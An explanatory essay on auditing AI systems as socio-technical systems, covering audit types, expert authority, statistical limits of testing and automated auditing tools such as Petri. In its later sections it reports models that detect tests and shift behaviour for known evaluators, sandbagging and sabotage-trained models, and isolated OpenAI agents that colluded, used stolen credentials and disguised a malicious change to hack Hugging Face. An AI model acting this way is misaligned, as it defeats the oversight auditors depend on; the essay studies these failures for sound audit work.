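# The human expert in auditing AI as a socio-technical system

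## What is an AI audit, and why is AI called a socio-technical system?

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or the organisation behind it, against stated criteria, so that others can hold the people responsible to account. The company or public body being examined is called the auditee. Auditors have audited hiring software, facial recognition, the risk scores judges see before releasing or detaining a defendant and, more recently, the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models. Mökander (2023) traces the demand for audits to governments and companies in the literature review *Auditing of AI*. Governments want a way to enforce new rules, as New York City does with its bias audits of hiring tools, and companies want to find faults before those faults lose them money or damage their reputation.

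Most people cannot check an AI system themselves, so they rely on an expert auditor. The auditor's expert authority is the standing that leads them to accept the verdict unchecked. Critics doubt that anyone can earn this authority in auditing AI. They argue that an AI system includes the people who use the model, the organisations that buy it and the rules they work under, and that no expert can understand all of this.

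A tool that ranks job applicants illustrates the dispute. A software company, the vendor, builds the tool and sells it to an employer. The employer enters a few thousand applications, the tool scores each one, and a recruiter reads down the ranked list until there are enough people to interview. Suppose someone now wants the tool audited.

### What counts as an audit

Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, observe that the word "audit" has come to cover almost any empirical study of an algorithm. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines more precise terms. An evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation running it. One example is counting how often the ranking tool puts women in its top tenth. Verification means confirming that one specific claim is true, such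 as the vendor's claim that it never trained the tool on photographs.

An audit can include both, but a qualified party has to carry it out systematically and base it on evidence. It also has to end in assurance, a statement that the evidence supports a claim or that the auditee meets a standard, given with a stated degree of confidence. The figure for women in the top tenth is an evaluation result. It becomes part of an audit once someone compares it with a rule on discrimination and signs a conclusion. Some signed conclusions deserve much more confidence than others. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels, from audits that rely heavily on what the company tells the auditor to audits that could rule out serious deception, which they think nobody can yet carry out.

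*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes impact assessments as open-ended inquiries into what a system might do to people, and the organisation that builds or uses the system usually conducts them. In an impact assessment, an employer could ask whether ranking applicants is a good idea at all. An auditor instead mostly compares the product's behaviour with expectations already written down and, as Raji and colleagues note, can therefore miss the wider consequences.

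Certification is a mark or permission that may follow an examination. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) explain in *Can AI be Auditable?* that the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, to complete a conformity assessment and attach a CE label before putting them on the market. In some cases a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, does the assessment. Certification gives a yes or no, whereas an auditor's report can list many faults and leave the decision to somebody else.

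### Who does the auditing, and what they look at

People in the field classify audits by the auditor's relationship to the auditee. In a first-party audit, the vendor's own staff test the ranking tool. In a second-party audit, the employer, as a customer, examines the tool or hires a consultant to do so. In a third-party audit, the auditor neither works for the auditee nor buys from or sells to it, apart from the audit itself.

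This is close to the convention that Raji and colleagues report. The words "apart from the audit itself" allow the vendor to pay the auditor. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the auditing field, instead classes a paid contractor as a second party and counts only someone with no contract with the auditee as a third party. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) does the same and puts the "big four" consulting firms among the second parties. The two schemes also disagree about outsiders. *Who Audits the Auditors?* treats the analysis of a criminal risk score by ProPublica journalists as a textbook third-party audit. Raji and colleagues value such investigations highly but note that convention does not count them as audits.

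The disagreement matters in practice because "third-party" is a selling point. *Who Audits the Auditors?* recounts that when the hiring-software company pymetrics marketed a study by outside academics as a third-party audit, other researchers protested in an open letter that pymetrics had paid for the study and that some of its employees were co-authors. The broad sense of the term does match financial auditing, where the company pays its auditor, but anyone who uses it has to ask separately who paid for the audit.

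Audits also differ in what the auditor examines. Mökander separates technology-oriented audits from process-oriented ones. In a technology-oriented audit, the auditor feeds inputs to the system, such as thousands of made-up CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, and studies the outputs. The auditor can often do this without the provider's permission. In a process-oriented audit, the auditor examines how the provider works, including how it trains its staff, assembles its data, tests the tool before release and monitors it afterwards. This usually requires the provider's cooperation, but it can show where a fault came from, whereas testing inputs and outputs only shows that the fault exists. Mökander wants auditors to combine the two approaches.

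Even an audit of both the model and the vendor's procedures can miss problems with how the employer uses the tool. In a technical audit, the auditor tests only the model, its data or its outputs. In a socio-technical audit, the auditor also looks at how people and organisations use the system and what happens to affected people, meaning those about whom or for whom the system decides. Mökander's review ends with a call for similar audits, which would examine what AI systems do to users and societies in real settings and over time.

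### Two ancestries

Sending in made-up applicants is an older idea than AI. In the 1960s and 1970s, new American laws prohibited racial discrimination in housing and employment. To find out who was obeying them, investigators sent out actors of different races with similar incomes, backgrounds and scripts. *Making Algorithms Public* (Geiger, Tandon and colleagues, 2024) recounts that, on average, landlords rejected the Black applicants more often and quoted them higher rents.

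Community groups helped with much of this work. Vecchione and colleagues trace the method to the 1940s and 1950s, when civic organisations worked with researchers to document race relations and some communities surveyed themselves after training from the researchers. They also describe large housing audits in the 1970s that the federal housing department sponsored and local groups helped to run. Later, researchers began using written applications. In a well-known 2004 study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent four invented CVs in response to each of more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements. Mökander reports that CVs with white-sounding names were 50% more likely to receive a callback than those with Black-sounding names. This approach let a few researchers run a very large experiment, but it tested only one stage of hiring. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of over 100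 such studies in which only 13 continued to the job offer, even though a good deal of further discrimination happened after the callback.

The other ancestor of the AI audit is the audit of company accounts. "Audit" comes from the Latin for a hearing, because Roman officials examined accounts that people gave aloud. Mökander dates the modern profession from 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to issue audited financial statements to investors. Shareholders could not watch the managers of a large company themselves, so they needed someone to do it for them. Mökander also takes up Michael Power's criticism, in *The Audit Society* (1997), that financial auditing is a "ritual of verification" whose main product is comfort.

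AI auditing has inherited two purposes from earlier kinds of audit. Researchers sent actors to landlords to find and expose discrimination, while accountants audit a company's books to reassure people who rely on them. An AI audit may serve either purpose, and you can't tell which from the word "audit" alone.

### The coin and the person who tosses it

Geiger and colleagues use a classroom exercise to show how much an audit depends on where the auditor draws the boundary of the system. Students toss a coin many times and count the heads to work out whether the coin is biased. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Deborah Nolan pointed out that it is hard to make a biased coin. Biased results usually come from the way a person tosses it. An auditor who tests only the coin, using fair tosses, will therefore miss the cheating, but can detect it with the same statistics by also observing the tosser.

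Counting how often a coin lands heads cannot settle whether anyone should use a coin toss to make a decision. An employer who picked staff by honestly tossing a fair coin would give every applicant the same odds, but the rejected applicants would still have a grievance. Geiger and colleagues argue that audits should open questions like this to public debate.

In the hiring case, the coin is the ranking model, the tosser is the recruiter who works from the list, and the decision to toss is the employer's decision to rank people by software. Together these form a socio-technical system, which is a technology along with the people, rules, organisations and institutions that make it work and that it affects. Scholars in science and technology studies describe technology in this way, and Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) urged machine-learning researchers to do the same in *Fairness and Abstraction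 in Sociotechnical Systems*. They compare a model to a mobile phone, which is useless without chargers, network companies, regulators and somebody else to call. Safety engineering supports this view, as Mökander notes that most accidents with engineered systems come from flawed requirements or mistakes in handling rather than from component failure.

On this view, the system around the ranking tool includes at least:

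- the model, the records from which it learned, and the scores it produces;
- the vendor's engineers and sales staff, and the managers who decide when the tool is ready;
- any firm that supplies data about applicants;
- the employer's personnel department, which chooses the settings and the cut-off score;
- the recruiter who reads the list and the manager who holds the interviews;
- the applicants, including those who never hear back;
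- discrimination law, and the regulators and courts that apply it.

Auditors can easily overlook the data supplier. Mökander retells a case from the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, in which a woman with a competitive CV could not get a job. A data-scraping program had confused her with someone who had the same name and postcode, so her file listed an alleged crime. An auditor who tested the vetting software on accurate files would have found nothing wrong with it.

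Selbst and colleagues blame errors of this family on abstraction, the programmer's habit of describing a system by its inputs and outputs and ignoring the rest. The habit makes software reusable. With fairness, they argue, it leads to a category error, because fairness is a property of hiring or of criminal justice and not of a tool inside them. They name five traps:

- Framing: modelling only part of the system in which fairness has to hold, such as the ranking but not the recruiter who overrides it.
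- Portability: taking a tool that suits one social setting into another, where it misleads or does harm.
- Formalism: treating a formula as the full meaning of fairness, which also depends on procedure and context and which people dispute.
- Ripple effect: overlooking how a new tool changes the behaviour and values of the people already there.
- Solutionism: never considering that the best answer may involve no technology.

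One objection is that nobody can examine a system that has no boundary. Selbst and colleagues largely agree. They argue that designing for every social contingency is impossible, and that including everything within the boundary would lose the benefits of abstraction. They recommend only that designers include at least one social element alongside the technical one, and disclose which parts were considered when someone declared the system fair.

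Some of this has since become widely accepted among people who want to audit frontier models. Brundage and colleagues also warn against "abstraction errors", meaning judging a whole organisation's risk from a test of one component in isolation. They want auditors to examine a company's software, computing hardware and governance. But they would still audit only the company that builds the model, leaving businesses that just deploy it, such as an employer using a ranking tool, to other kinds of oversight.

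### Three kinds of expert

Auditing a wider system requires more kinds of knowledge, and "expert" can mean different people. A technical specialist understands models, data and statistics, and could design the test with the made-up CVs. A domain expert knows the field where the system is used. In hiring, this could be a recruiter or an employment lawyer; for software that reads scans, a radiologist; and for a benefits system, a caseworker. A professional auditor knows how to plan an examination, gather evidence, stay independent and write a conclusion that strangers can rely on, but may know little about machine learning or hiring.

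Until recently, anyone could call themselves an AI auditor. *Who Audits the Auditors?* listed 438 people in or around the field, including company engineers, consultants, journalists, academics and campaigners. Of the 152 who answered its questionnaire, only 56 had ever taken part in an audit. According to CalMatters' bill-tracking page *AB 1405* (2026), California enacted a law in September 2026 that begins to make the professional auditor a legal category. From January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct the audits it covers without registering, and registered auditors must turn down work where a financial or employment tie would be likely to impair their independence. Licensed accountants who meet certain conditions are exempt from some of these requirements, which suggests that legislators had accountancy in mind as a model.

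Hardly anyone is all three kinds of expert. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep knowledge of AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, and they suggest using subcontractors or a consortium when one organisation lacks some of that expertise.

### What accountability requires

An audit report does not by itself hold anyone to account, however good the audit team. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, which may be a court, a parliament, a superior or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify what it did. The forum can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences.

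For Bovens, an actor is accountable only if it can face consequences. These can be as informal as bad publicity and need not follow every time, but if they are impossible, the actor is only providing information. A vendor that publishes bias figures for its ranking tool is being transparent, which helps a forum but is not enough for accountability. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies the same test to AI and illustrates it with Magna Carta, which in 1215 provided for 25 barons to watch over the king and, as Kun reads it, allowed them to use military force if he broke its terms.

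In the hiring case, the vendor and the employer are the actors, and the forum might be a regulator, a court or the applicants. The auditor usually stands between the actors and the forum and provides findings for the forum to judge. Public audit offices are in a similar position. Bovens writes that they can expose waste and suggest improvements but usually have to leave it to parliament to apply pressure.

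The auditor of the ranking tool therefore faces two separate problems. The first is whether an expert, or a team with all three kinds of expertise, can understand a system that ranges from old personnel records to a recruiter's reading habits. The second is whether they can govern it, that is, get the vendor, the employer and the recruiter to act differently.

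## Can a human expert understand a whole AI system?

Understanding a system can mean several things, and an auditor who has achieved one may be far from achieving the others. The most demanding is a full account of the mechanism, which would let an auditor explain, step by step, why the ranking tool placed one applicant 40th and another 400th. Reliable prediction is less demanding. The auditor must know what the system will do in ordinary use, including with applicants nobody has tried it on, whether or not anyone can explain why. Doctors prescribed aspirin on this basis for some seventy years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. The least demanding is knowing enough to support one claim about a particular version, use and period. An auditor might sign a statement that in March, at this employer's settings, version 4 of the tool put women in its top tenth about as often as men with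 similar CVs. The auditor would have to count carefully to support that statement, but wouldn't need to explain how the model works or predict what it will do in April.

People who say that no expert can understand an AI system often mean that no expert can give a full account of it. An auditor often needs only to support a bounded claim about the system, although readers of the audit may take that claim for a prediction. The usual arguments against expert understanding vary widely in strength depending on whether the goal is a full account, a bounded claim or a prediction.

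### Opacity

Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguishes three reasons why people cannot see how a spam filter, search engine or credit scoring system reaches its results. Companies and states keep the workings secret, most people lack the technical training to follow them, and machine learning adds some opacity of its own because of how its algorithms work and the scale at which they must run to be useful.

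Hiring an expert can solve a lack of training, and a law or contract can overcome secrecy by opening the files. But a machine-learning model can stay opaque even to the engineers who built it and have every file. If the model ranks CVs, for example, the training process adjusted a great many numbers until the rankings matched old hiring records. The engineers did not write the rule that puts one CV above another, and nobody chose any of those numbers for a reason.

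For an ordinary audit, though, commercial secrecy is a bigger obstacle than the opacity of machine learning. An auditor can count how many women reach the top tenth without knowing what any number inside the model does, and can forecast next month's rankings fairly well from a large sample of this month's. But both tasks require the applicants' records. Opacity therefore mostly prevents a full account of the system, while secrecy can also prevent bounded claims and predictions.

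### How far explanation has got

Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a neural network. Those at the AI companies have the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), expertise and plenty of computing power, so their progress is a fair measure of how much of the opacity effort can remove.

Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to concentrate on understanding models' mechanisms completely, by breaking models down into interpretable components and describing how these interact. This proved difficult, and over the past year the team has turned towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months. Lindsey adds that partial answers have become more urgent because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so investigators learn less from reading the models' output.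 *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar turn at Google DeepMind, away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

Some researchers are more optimistic. Much of the pessimism came from neurons, the small units that make up a network, because many seemed to have several unrelated functions. The most famous example, in an early image model, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The standard explanation was that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated ideas. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Cammarata argues that the field misread this evidence, some of which Cammarata had helped to find. Almost no neurons in the last layer of that image model were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the model's design, with no change to its size or training data. From preliminary checks of a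 language model, Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function (counting a neuron's positive and negative responses separately) and that only 2 to 4% remain unexplained. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

Cammarata offers this as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what one counts as a single job. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) support the hypothesis in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from the same company, Goodfire. They find that short descriptions fit neurons well and that researchers can predict when the neurons fire.

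If all of this holds up, the auditor of the ranking tool would have something like a labelled parts list, but would still be far from knowing how the parts will work together on an unfamiliar CV. Even a complete account of the model would explain only how it produces the score, not how people use it, such as a recruiter who stops reading at the 30th name.

Even a partial look inside a model can already support limited claims about it. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined "unlearning" methods, which developers use to make a model forget hazardous knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, and examining the neurons helped show how. An auditor might have to verify a developer's claim to have removed something, and could easily have accepted it here after only questioning the model.

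### Seeing is not knowing

Critics of transparency doubt that access to a system's files would help an auditor much. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford (2018) question the assumption that being able to see a system means being able to know how it works and govern it. They describe ten limits of the transparency ideal, and ask whether anyone can open a "black box" and whether that would ever be enough.

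An auditor who has all the ranking model's weights can see everything in the model, but will know almost nothing about it until somebody does months of work like Cammarata's. Krywko reports a similar point about documents in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026). It comes from the Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo, who claims to have audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo says that a million documents are as useless to an auditor as none, and he thinks auditors mainly need access to people.

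That seems too strong when the auditor has a narrow question. The employer's cut-off score in March is in one of the million documents, and an auditor who knows to ask for it can look it up. Ananny and Crawford's argument counts most against giving a full account of the system and somewhat less against predicting what it will do, since logs of past behaviour help with forecasts even when nobody can explain that behaviour. But proving even a modest claim, such as that the tool ranks women lower, does not make the vendor fix the tool.

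### What 10,000 clean tests can show

An auditor who cannot explain a system can still test it. If an auditor runs 10,000 independent tests of a chatbot and sees no failures, the chatbot might still fail at some unknown rate.

Call the true failure rate *p*. Each test passes with probability 1 − *p*, so all 10,000 pass with probability (1 − *p*)^10,000. At the customary 95% confidence, the auditor looks for the highest failure rate that would still give a clean run 5% of the time:

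(1 − *p*)^10,000 = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/10,000

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up from 2.996. The true failure rate may be zero, but the tests cannot rule out a rate of up to about 3 in 10,000. If people use the chatbot a million times a day, that could mean up to about 300 failures a day. To lower the limit to one failure a day, the auditor would need about three million clean tests.

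How much 300 chatbot failures matter depends on what they are. Giving 300 people dangerous medical advice is much more serious than getting 300 train times wrong.

The calculation gives no information about the mechanism, and it supports a prediction only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. Both conditions are easy to break. If the 10,000 tests are 100 questions, each reworded a hundred times in ways that make no difference to the model, the auditor has closer to 100 tests, and the limit rises to about 3 in 100. Rewording that does make a difference is also a problem. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, measured whether models disclose that they are AI when asked. Among 17 text models, the share of direct questions that led to disclosure ranged from 8% to 92%. Yet the phrasing of the question explained 26 to 37% of the variation in responses,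 while the choice of model explained only 10 to 18%. An auditor who had written all the questions in one style could have been confident in a figure that was quite wrong.

The figure also doesn't cover users who are trying to cause a failure. They don't choose their questions at random, and once one of them finds a question that works, others can use it repeatedly. In every case, the results show only that the chatbot passed these 10,000 tests.

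### Models that notice the examiner

A model may also treat the auditor differently from other users. *User awareness in frontier models*, a study by Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues for the non-profit lab Transluce, published in August 2026, tested Claude with 280 user identities. The researchers used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which shows the model the user's email address. Seventy of the identities belonged to well-known people in AI, another seventy had the same employers but made-up names, and the rest were celebrities from other fields and ordinary Americans. Each "user" set Claude tasks unrelated to their identity: predicting its own conduct in ethical dilemmas, estimating its chances of solving hard problems, grading answers and dealing with requests that sounded potentially harmful.

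On average the differences were tiny. With the famous AI people, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and its grades were 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. The differences were much larger for a few individuals. With Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, Claude was 5 points less confident, reasoned before answering 25 points more often, and responded to borderline requests with suspicion 7.3 points less often. With Emily Bender, a linguist known for criticising language models, it was suspicious 14 points more often. In a smaller comparison of 24 models from six families, Askell's identity lowered this kind of confidence in 22 models, and the drop was statistically significant in 16.

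Safety researchers, the kind of people who audit frontier models, produced the biggest shifts. They would not have noticed this from reading the model's reasoning, because Claude mentioned who the user was in fewer than 1% of the main trials and the possibility that it was in a test in 1.5%. Some older models mentioned the user's identity more often. GLM-4.6 did so in 64% of its reasoning traces, while the latest GPT and Claude models did so in under 3%.

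An auditor can log in under a false name, and probably should, but Zhong and colleagues note that models can recognise some authors by their writing style alone. Chiodo told Krywko that auditors need to sample a model's behaviour when it does not think anyone is looking. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce and co-wrote the study, objected that sampling random interactions doesn't let you anticipate new problems. Both have a point. A sample of last month's real conversations supports a limited claim about that month, free of any examiner's influence. But to find out what the model will do in a situation that hasn't come up yet, somebody has to construct the situation and risk the model noticing that it is a test.

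Auditors cannot always tell whether a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. When the outside evaluator Apollo Research tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the model seldom deceived anyone. According to Fortune (2025), Apollo could not rule out that this was partly because the model had detected the test. Anthropic raises the same doubt about its own audits. It says that before a worrying transcript counts as evidence about real use, someone has to ask whether a similar situation could plausibly arise outside the audit and whether the model would behave the same way there.

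Looking inside the model can help. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool in which one part turns a snapshot of a model's internal activity into a written description and the other tries to rebuild the activity from that description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry some information about the activity. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool detected cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but did not mention this in its output. The training does not require the descriptions to be faithful, however, so the researchers had to corroborate the findings by other methods.

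Deliberate concealment is harder still. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a team of three or four specialists who knew exactly what they were looking for had to work out which of five models were hiding their abilities. They classified only one correctly, then two after they were allowed to retrain the models. This result doesn't establish an error rate for auditors, because there was only one such team and its opponents had trained the models to fool it.

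### After the auditor leaves

An AI system can also change while the auditor is working, because vendors release new versions and employers change settings without telling anyone. If the employer in the hiring case lowers the cut-off score in April, the system changes even though the model stays the same.

Findings about one version of a model may not hold for another. Zhong and colleagues found that the effect of Askell's identity on grading did not steadily grow or shrink as developers released newer models. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, showed a larger shift in grading than Opus 4.8. An auditor who had measured the effect in a few versions could not have estimated it for the next by extrapolating. To make their results reproducible, the researchers had to fix the version of Claude Code and even the date that the model saw.

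Changes to an AI system are mainly a problem for prediction. A full account of version 4, if anyone had one, would stay true of that version after later updates, and a claim limited to March would stay true too. But somebody might read the March claim in November and assume it still applies. An auditor can reduce this risk by naming the version and settings and listing the changes that would require a new audit.

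### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation found a way to communicate and together hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, then sent two of its staff and a contractor from the research group Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one), and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. Nine OpenAI researchers also answered questions in some depth. METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it free use of its models, of which it used roughly $400,000 worth.

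With this, the investigators worked out which models had taken part, the order of the main events, how the agents had cooperated and what reasons they had given for joining in. To estimate how complete their evidence was, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the relevant message traffic.

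All of these claims are limited to particular models between two dates. The agreed scope left out mechanism (how the behaviour had arisen in training) and prediction (whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances). It also left out whether OpenAI's safeguards worked. The investigators could not run experiments on the main model involved because OpenAI had closed off access to it after the incident.

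Even the bounded claims depended on help that the investigators did not fully trust. Three people cannot read that much text in six days, so AI agents did most of the reading. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the humans could only spot-check. One agent missed a large amount of data while making a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR noticed no outright lies, but is not confident that it would have caught them.

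The human investigators also made mistakes. They first thought a recurring word in the messages referred to a project phase, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. Each return visit led them to revise and expand their report substantially. METR says it is less confident in its understanding of this incident than it would be for a simpler one that people could investigate by hand. It also says an investigation like this would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI.

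### Who holds the whole picture?

One reply is that no one person has to understand everything. Airliners fly even though no single engineer understands every part of one. ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025), from a professional body for accountants, also assumes that no one person has all the skills to audit how an organisation manages its AI.

Chiodo goes further. He told Krywko that an audit team must have a counterpart for every role on the development team, and that nobody can audit a role without one. This makes sense for judging how a company works, since a data engineer knows which shortcuts data engineers take, while a lawyer interviewing one may not think to ask about them. But the requirement is too strict for checking a single bounded claim. Auditors can count the women in the top tenth without a counterpart to the vendor's chip specialist.

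A bigger difficulty with mirroring is that the audit team inherits the developer's idea of where the system ends. The company that makes the ranking tool doesn't employ the recruiters who use it, so a team that copied the company's roles would include nobody who knows how recruiters read a list. And if the company has given no one the job of checking what employers do with the scores, the audit team will lack that role too, even though a missing role is one of the first things an auditor ought to notice.

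A team with all the right people still has to put its knowledge together. Four specialists could audit the system that rejected the woman whose file listed a stranger's alleged crime. The first tests the model and finds that it treats accurate files fairly. The data specialist finds that 99% of the files are accurate. A recruitment expert finds that recruiters follow the ranking consistently, and a lawyer finds that the employer's written procedures comply with the law. All four can be right and she still doesn't get an interview, because her file is one of the few with errors, the model marks it down as it should, and the recruiter looks only at the ranking.

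The lead auditor, who signs the report, is normally responsible for looking for such combinations. But the lead auditor cannot redo the statistician's or the lawyer's work, and mostly has to take it on trust. So the audit team itself relies on expert authority, and the person with the widest view of the system gets most of it second-hand. The company may not have a better view. While METR was investigating, OpenAI's own inquiry was still running, and its staff were still revising their understanding of what had happened.

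Nobody has a full account of the whole system, and when the system includes people, perhaps nobody ever will. But a lead auditor can realistically keep track of which claims the team can support, who vouches for each, and which connections between them no one has examined. In the hiring case, the auditor would have to note that nobody had checked what happens to an applicant whose file is wrong.

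## Can AI systems do the auditing for the expert?

METR's investigators had to leave most of their reading to AI agents. Some researchers want auditors to do this routinely. Anthropic argued in 2025, in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, that human audits of alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended) take time and are hard to validate, so auditors need methods that scale as models grow more powerful. The company also argues that modern models behave in far more ways than researchers can test by hand, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*.

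AI auditors can also be cheap. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) reports that an automated check of 50 bioinformatics tasks used to test AI agents cost less than $15. Five models together found 83.3% of the known faults, and the check found errors that human reviewers had missed.

People who argue that AI systems can do the auditing usually still want a human to judge the result. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) would let AI systems gather evidence and propose findings, but only a named person with the authority to withhold the audit opinion could issue it. The expert would then mostly judge evidence that AI systems have collected, so the audit would depend heavily on how good that evidence is and whether the expert can tell.

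### How an automated audit works

The best-known tool is Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*. An audit involves three models: an auditor, a judge and the target under examination. Suppose a company wants to audit a chat assistant that helps recruiters. The process that Anthropic describes would go roughly like this:

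1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to try. Here, a recruiter in a hurry asks the assistant to drop older applicants without recording why. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, the current version, comes with more than 170 ready-made seeds.
2. The auditor model turns the seed into a scene. It writes the assistant's standing instructions, plays the recruiter and invents tools for the assistant to use, such as an applicant database.
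3. The target replies or uses a tool, and the auditor makes up the tool's output. If one approach leads nowhere, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another.
4. The judge model reads the finished transcript and scores it for behaviours such as deception.
5. The researcher reads a selection of transcripts, often those with the highest scores, and revises the seeds.

The target may notice that the audit scenario is invented. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, supplied the auditor with system prompts, tool definitions and code from real deployments. On their measure of how well audit transcripts pass for real ones, the average score rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, which still leaves many audits recognisable.

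### What the agents catch

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, but did not train them to hide it. They also included two harmless versions. Petri, an automated auditing tool, generated about 2,100 transcripts. Samuel Bowman, a co-author who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs. Bowman classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the harmless models.

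Without Bowman, Petri exposed only one of the three saboteurs, although it had already generated the evidence against the other two. In one transcript, a model reasoned that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic, yet the overall summary did not flag that model. The scores for individual transcripts were almost always right, but averaging them over thousands of transcripts, many of which showed milder misbehaviour, obscured the serious cases. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. This required only the judgement that one clear confession matters more than an unremarkable average, not special insight into neural networks.

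The result covers five models and one auditor, and the saboteurs made no effort to hide. Agents have a harder time with models that try to hide. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used 56 target models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and not to confess to it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, investigated each target and then made ten guesses. When the agent could only chat with the target, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. This rose to 58.0% with the best extra tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue. Anthropic's 2025 post reported 13% for its first investigator agent, but in a different game, so the gap between that figure and these doesn't measure progress.

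These experiments reveal little about false alarms, because Treutlein and colleagues had only two harmless models and Sheshadri and colleagues had none. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, measured false alarms in a narrower task, checking short programs. A model from one vendor wrote the programs, and a model from another vendor read each one eight times. The second model caught 30.0% of the 110 defective programs and wrongly flagged 16.0% of the 150 correct ones. The defective programs were hard cases, since all had passed the tests that the auditor could see. Many of the misses may also have been excusable, because the instructions often left unclear what the program should do.

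Rates like these can create a lot of work for people. Suppose an auditor with the same rates checks 1,000 programs, of which 50 are defective. It catches 15 of the 50 and wrongly flags 152 of the other 950. A human must then sort through 167 flags, of which about one in eleven is real, and 35 defective programs go unnoticed.

The wording of the task can change the rates too. When Dong told the auditor to judge one step of a scientific program rather than the whole problem, false flags fell from 68.7% to 36.0%, and the share of defects caught fell from 87.7% to 72.8%. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, found similar sensitivity when they used Petri to look for reward hacking, which here meant cheating on impossible coding tasks. In one pairing of auditor and target, the average score rose from 1.7 to 6.1 on a ten-point scale after the auditor received records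 of the target's past behaviour. Most of the increase across the pairings also appeared when the auditor received only the summary of a research paper about such cheating.

The target model was the same each time, so a Petri score does not measure how often a model misbehaves. Petri is much better suited to finding examples of bad behaviour, which a person can then read and judge.

### When the auditor shares the fault

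METR's investigation shows that an AI auditor can understate deception when it runs on a model like the one it is examining. One of the agents in the attack used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a Hugging Face project and gave the change a harmless-sounding description. METR had an AI agent write up the episode, and the write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI agent, reviewing the episode, suggested that the first may have overstated how concerning it was. METR has no specific evidence that either agent played down the deception on purpose, but their accounts would still have misled METR's readers.

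Graders may also favour output like their own. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that models preferred their own work to better work by people. A grader with this bias could pass a target because it writes the way the grader does. Dong's comparison of two auditing models does not isolate the effect of sharing a vendor with the programs' author. The model from the same vendor caught far fewer defects than the outside auditor, but it also flagged far fewer correct programs (3.3% against 16.0%), and Dong ran the two models with different settings.

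Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate how much shared faults would cost. Suppose an audited agent and its auditor each miss a proportion *p* of faults, and their misses have correlation *ρ*, where 0 means they are unrelated and 1 means they always coincide. The chance that both miss a fault is:

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*)

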